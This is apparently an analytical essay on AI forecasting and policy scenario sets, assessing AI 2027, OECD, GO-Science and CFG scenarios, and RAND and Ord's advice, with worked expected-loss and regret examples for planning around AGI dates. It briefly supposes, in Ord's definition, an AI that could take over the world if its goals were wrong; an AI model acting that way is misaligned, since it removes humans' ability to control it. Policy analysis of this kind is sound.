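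Much of the scenario's numerical accuracy came from extending trends that any forecaster could have used. The AI Digest survey of 421 people covered three of the same subjects, which allows a rough comparison. The scenario's revenue forecast for OpenAI was about 10% too low, while the survey's median forecast for three companies combined was almost 50% too low. Both overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI. The scenario did better overall, but its authors wrote a few months later and did not work from the survey's outdated revenue figure. Three subjects are also too few to show that writing a story helped.

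The hardest part of the *AI 2027* story is still almost untested. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first right doesn't show that the second is right. The blog's author similarly argued that people who expect explosive AI progress and people who expect slower change make much the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, saying careful work should turn up evidence before then. METR's report is the first substantial evidence of this kind, and it favours the faster view.

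*My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's rival forecast, predicted that at the end of 2027 AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. Lifland agreed at the time that this was the more likely outcome. The prediction already looks doubtful, because Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has since helped settle a maths problem that had been open for 87 years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude makes the prediction even harder to defend.

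The scenario has been most useful to its authors as a benchmark. Kokotajlo writes a detailed path, waits, checks whether events are following it, and then speeds up or slows down the rest. In August, adjusting to 75% of the story's pace gave him mid-2027 for the automated coder. Unlike a single date, this method lets a forecaster learn from dozens of small events before the large one arrives. But it assumes that one adjustment fits the whole story, and by November public attention was far behind the story while the speed-up of research was months ahead of it.

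## Scenario sets for AI policy, and deciding without a reliable date

*AI 2027* describes one path to superhuman AI, and its authors then adjusted the speed. A government needs to consider several paths, because a law or a budget has to work in whichever scenario occurs. Several organisations have therefore published sets of deliberately different AI scenarios. Officials can use these to find weaknesses in a policy, but they still have to choose one without knowing when advanced AI will come.

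### How three sets are built

The simplest set comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy. Its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) presents four scenarios that differ mainly in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has variations, and the paper uses the OECD's own AI capability indicators to define what AI can do in each.

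The British government's scenarios vary more. For the first version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials consulted over 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties. They combined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations, and removed those that made no sense. The experts then voted on the remaining 13 and chose the five they found most diverse and informative. All five were deliberately difficult, because an easy future would do little to test a policy.

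GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026. It has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
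| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for access in the scenario and a 2 in an annex. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than what existed in mid-2026. GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

The third set, *The future of AI* from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Nine yes-or-no questions underlie these two axes and give 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

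CFG's questions can serve as signposts because most have measurable answers. "Automated AI research" means AI that makes the whole research process at least three times faster. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a "narrow" American lead over China is less than a year. By these definitions, late 2026 probably has a narrow American lead, no clear front-runner, and no automated research yet. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled suggests that automated research could come soon. GO-Science has users choose their own signposts by asking them what they would need to measure to know which future was coming.

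Judgements of plausibility shaped the sets as much as the axes did. CFG threw out every combination with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but no automated research, calling such a race unrealistic. GO-Science's Open Frontier is close to what CFG discarded. In that scenario, progress slows and AI doesn't fully automate research, but the world still splits into American and Chinese spheres, with cyberwarfare and conflict in East Asia. A government that relies on one team's set therefore also relies on that team's judgement of what is plausible.

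### Checking the scenarios against 2025 and 2026

CFG finished its scenarios in April 2025, and the slowest one, "Plateau", contains many statements about the following two years.

| In "Plateau" | What happened |
|---|---|
| Specialised AI agents, such as coding agents, catch on before general ones | They did |
| A European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025 | American and Chinese companies still dominated |
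| Money for huge data centres becomes harder to find | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025 |
| Coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026 | Broadly true |
| Talk of an AI arms race has largely faded by late 2026 | Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security |
| Progress has levelled off by late 2026 | Progress sped up |

"Plateau" did well on how people would use AI and badly on its main premise, that AI would run out of good data and investors would lose interest. This doesn't count heavily against CFG, which offered the scenario as one possibility among five. Rapid progress was also more likely to contradict "Plateau" than the other four, so its grade is weak evidence about them. Its dated statements were still useful, because a planner who had noted the ones about funding could have seen by early 2026 that events were moving away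 from the scenario.

However, the scenario is harder to refute than it looks. It describes AI stalling, but in its second ending a huge training run in 2027 succeeds and AI agents improve sharply, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

GO-Science revised its slow scenario before the 2030 deadline. In the original, "AI Disappoints", AI improves more slowly than many people expected and investors look for the next big thing. By 2026 GO-Science was calling the nearest equivalent "Slow Burn", because AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The change was sensible, but it means nobody will grade the original set as written in 2030.

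The new set already looks cautious in places. In the two slow-progress scenarios, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights. Mathematics is among the fields where AI far outperforms experts in the two middle scenarios, but not in the slow ones. Zvi reported that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis five months after the set was published. Alpöge guided much of the work, so the proof doesn't refute the slow scenarios, but their description of mathematics in 2030 may already be out of date.

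The middle scenarios are supposed to continue current trends. GO-Science reports that the task time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months, although GO-Science gives a doubling time of seven months elsewhere in the same document. By 2030, AI in these scenarios can do tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 160 hours, or 3.7 doublings from 12 hours, so the time horizon would reach a month in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

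GO-Science warns that most work is messier than METR's tasks and says that its scenarios don't simply extend one benchmark. This may justify a delay relative to the trend. But an official who reads the middle scenarios as "the trend continues" would be planning for slower progress than the trend implies.

### Katzke's case for scenarios

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, argues that people working on those risks should use scenarios because nobody forecasts AI reliably. Experts disagree widely, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Forecasters also have no reference class for a transition to advanced AI, because humanity has never had one. Metaculus predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued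 for months without agreeing on the risk of extinction from AI.

Katzke suggests choosing a few "strategic parameters", such as when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, and testing each strategy in every combination of them. Three dates and three levels of difficulty give nine scenarios, which one person can work through, but the number grows quickly as parameters are added. A study of European competition law used five parameters with 486 combinations, so it tested the law against one parameter at a time. This misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, an early arrival might be bad in general but welcome if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

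Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, with more than 15 million possible combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Katzke objected that such scenarios can be no better than the forecasts they come from. A commenter replied that experts who disagree about dates may still agree on how one development leads to another, in which case the clusters could be more reliable than the dates. Katzke accepted this in principle but pointed out that experts would have to agree on 91 pairwise relationships among the 14 parameters. Researchers could test whether they do by asking for conditional forecasts.

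The same commenter thought Katzke had made forecasting look worse than it is. According to one participant, the 2022 tournament had few people with real expertise in machine learning. The commenter argued that extending trends in spending, chips and the effects of scale would have been a stronger baseline than the tournament's forecasts. The commenter also suspected that the people best placed to predict AI progress work at the leading companies and can't say what they know. These are good objections to the claim that AI can't be forecast at all, but they are weaker against the case for scenarios, since Katzke presents scenarios and forecasts as complementary.

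Katzke concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely, so they still need to forecast.

### Looking for gaps in a policy

Policymakers can use a scenario to find flaws in a policy before deciding how likely the scenario is. GO-Science tests a policy by asking, for each scenario, what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what would have to start, stop or change today.

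Suppose a ministry plans to retrain displaced office workers as junior programmers and pay for it out of income tax. In all five GO-Science scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 or is far better at software engineering than people are. The choice of occupation therefore fails in every scenario, and the ministry should drop it. The funding works in Augmented Growth, where unemployment stays stable and wages rise, but not in Transformation Economy, where unemployment reaches recession levels and income tax revenue falls just as more people need the courses. To fix this, the ministry might only need to add a clause that lets it draw on another source of money.

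If the repair were expensive, the ministry would have to ask how likely the Transformation Economy scenario is. The set gives no probability for it, for reasons much like those in the dispute over emissions scenarios.

Users end up making such judgements anyway. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its planning and kept only the three in which AI becomes highly capable. It reasoned that the question for the health service was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may be right, but dropping the other two scenarios amounts to giving them little weight. It also leaves out a test the department might have wanted, of what happens to a hospital programme built around AI that never becomes reliable enough.

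### RAND's advice on forecasts and triggers

In their 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios are worth preparing for, instead of picking a date and optimising for it. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would be terrible.

The usual argument for preparing early is that being too late is worse than being too early. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, they will only have trained experts and built testing centres sooner than necessary. Sarma and colleagues also take the opposing case seriously. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions those rules prevent. Taken to extremes, the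 argument for preparing early would justify almost any precaution.

They therefore prioritize investments that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other measures should wait for evidence suited to the subject. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do in tests, before its release. Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages, if the government has already built the means to deliver it.

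To make this work, Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either one would call for rethinking plans that assume a late arrival. The first may not be far off, since GO-Science already mentions early signs of AI doing tasks that take weeks.

The same report later warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers designed to last, but policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these events. It is hard to predict which threshold will matter. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open, but a review is much easier to ignore than an automatic response.

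### Ord's case for a broad range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume nearly all the others are wrong. Many of the forecasters also have broad ranges. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

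Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts from early 2026 by American presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Under this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

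Ord thinks politicians are likely to make two mistakes with a range like this. They may pick whichever date suits them, since experts consider it credible, or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude measures. The conditions to plan for also depend on the date. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips, so a plan for a late arrival can't just be the early plan started later.

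Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI arrives within that time. On these estimates, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

One reader agreed about the range of dates but disagreed about how to act on it. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The reader argued that most people should still focus on work aimed at an early arrival, because fewer people are doing it, the near future is easier to plan for, and an early arrival is more dangerous. Such work also tends to stay useful if AI arrives late. Ord thinks governments should hedge more against an early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on one. Ord and the reader disagree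 about how to divide the effort, which depends on how much each kind of work achieves as well as on the dates.

### Three plans and three dates

The choice of plan can depend heavily on the whole range of dates, as an invented example shows. Suppose AGI can arrive only in 2027, 2032 or 2045. A government can prepare fully for arrival in 2032, follow a staged plan that starts cheaply and expands when triggers occur, or take emergency measures now. The table gives each plan's loss, counting both harm and wasted money.

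| Plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2032 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Staged plan with triggers | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Emergency measures now | 15 | 35 | 60 |

If the chances of the three dates are 30%, 40% and 30%, the expected loss from planning for 2032 is

$$0.3\times100+0.4\times10+0.3\times20=40.$$

The same sum gives 24.5 for the staged plan and 36.5 for emergency measures. The staged plan is therefore best, even though 2032 is both the median and the most likely date.

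A government that doesn't trust any probabilities can compare plans by regret, which is the difference between a plan's loss and the smallest loss possible for the same AGI date. If AGI comes in 2027, planning for 2032 has a regret of 85, because emergency measures would have led to a loss of only 15. The largest regret across the dates is 85 for that plan, 40 for emergency measures and 15 for the staged plan. The staged plan is again the best of the three, and it is the robust choice because its largest regret is the smallest.

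Now suppose the chances are 2%, 58% and 40%. The median is still 2032, but planning for 2032 has the lowest expected loss, at 15.8, compared with 22.2 for the staged plan and 44.6 for emergency measures. A forecaster who reports only the median would give the government the same answer in both cases, even though the best plan is different.

Scenarios without probabilities don't help either. The regrets are unchanged, so a government that minimises its largest regret still chooses the staged plan. On average, that plan costs 6.4 more than planning for 2032, in exchange for protection against something with a 2% chance. The government may want that protection, but leaving likelihood out of the rule doesn't make the rule neutral about it.

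The government can choose between the staged plan and planning for 2032 without an exact distribution. The staged plan is better whenever the chance of 2027 is above 12.5%, and worse whenever it is below about 7%, however the remaining probability is divided between the later dates. Forecasters who disagree about everything after 2030 could still settle the choice if they agreed that the chance of 2027 was at least 15%. For this decision, a good estimate of the chance of the earliest date is more useful than a better median.

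Emergency measures are better than the staged plan only if the chance of AGI in 2027 is above 50%, and that threshold rises if there is any chance of AGI arriving in 2045. In November 2026, *AI 2027* forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development, while Zvi put the chance at somewhat under 50%. If that milestone counted as AGI, this fairly small disagreement could determine which of two very different plans is better.

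### Missing evidence and missing futures

Nobody appears to have studied whether AI scenario sets lead to better policy. GO-Science reports that its scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them, which shows that officials like them. Its account of the health department describes interviews and improved scenarios, but no policy that changed as a result.

Defenders can reply that the scenario sets are new and that prevented policy failures can't be observed. The fishery experiment also gives some reason to expect that people who use scenarios will make more robust choices. But a ministry could get better evidence cheaply. It could give the scenarios to a randomly chosen half of the teams reviewing similar policies, then ask outsiders to judge the flaws each team found. This would test whether scenarios help teams find flaws, the most direct benefit advocates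 promise, though it wouldn't show whether the policies worked better.

A scenario set can also leave out what actually happens. All five of GO-Science's scenarios assume that neither regulation nor a public backlash stops AI from developing as described. Three months after publication, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were talking openly about slowing down. GO-Science also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, so no scenario combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. It acknowledges that law, habit or distrust could keep very capable AI from spreading, a future that might matter more to a labour ministry than any of the five.

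CFG considered it plausible that powerful AI models could be free to download without anyone misusing them on a large scale, but it left that future out because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers. This makes sense in a tool for finding weaknesses, but anyone who judges the danger of open models by counting scenarios will overestimate it.

The usual reply is that any usable set of scenarios leaves out nearly every possible combination of outcomes. Six uncertainties with five levels each have 15,625 combinations, and nobody will read more than a handful of scenarios. GO-Science tries to make up for this with "shocks", in which users ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. This can work, but users have to think of the right shock themselves.

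### Triggers that come too late

The staged plan in the example depends on somebody acting when a trigger occurs, and Sarma and colleagues' account of past milestones suggests that nobody may. Suppose the government responds in time with probability $q$, and that the loss in 2027 is 100 instead of 30 if it doesn't. With chances of 30%, 40% and 30% for the three dates, the staged plan's expected loss becomes

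$$45.5-21q.$$

At $q=1$ this equals the original 24.5. The staged plan is the best of the three when $q$ is above about 43%, so even fairly unreliable triggers are worth having. Below that, emergency measures are better. A government that knows it is slow to react should therefore do more in advance than a faster one that believes the same forecasts.

A trigger can also work as intended and still leave too little time to respond. Suppose a ministry needs a year to respond and wants to be ready when AI can do a month's work, or 160 hours. If the task time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be set at 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 49 hours. A trigger set at a full week's work, or 40 hours, could therefore go off several months too late. By GO-Science's figures, AI had already reached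 12 hours in February 2026.

Sarma and colleagues say the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That seems wrong for any measure that takes two years to set up. It also fits poorly with their own warning that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They see this as a reason to start immediately on whatever can be done quickly, and to watch many indicators continuously, as traders do, because annual reports would be too slow.

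Better monitoring gives a government more warning, but an unemployment insurance scheme still takes years to legislate and set up. Sarma and colleagues accept this and want governments to build such schemes before the job losses appear. A government has to decide on slow measures like these before the trigger occurs, using whatever probabilities it has at the time.
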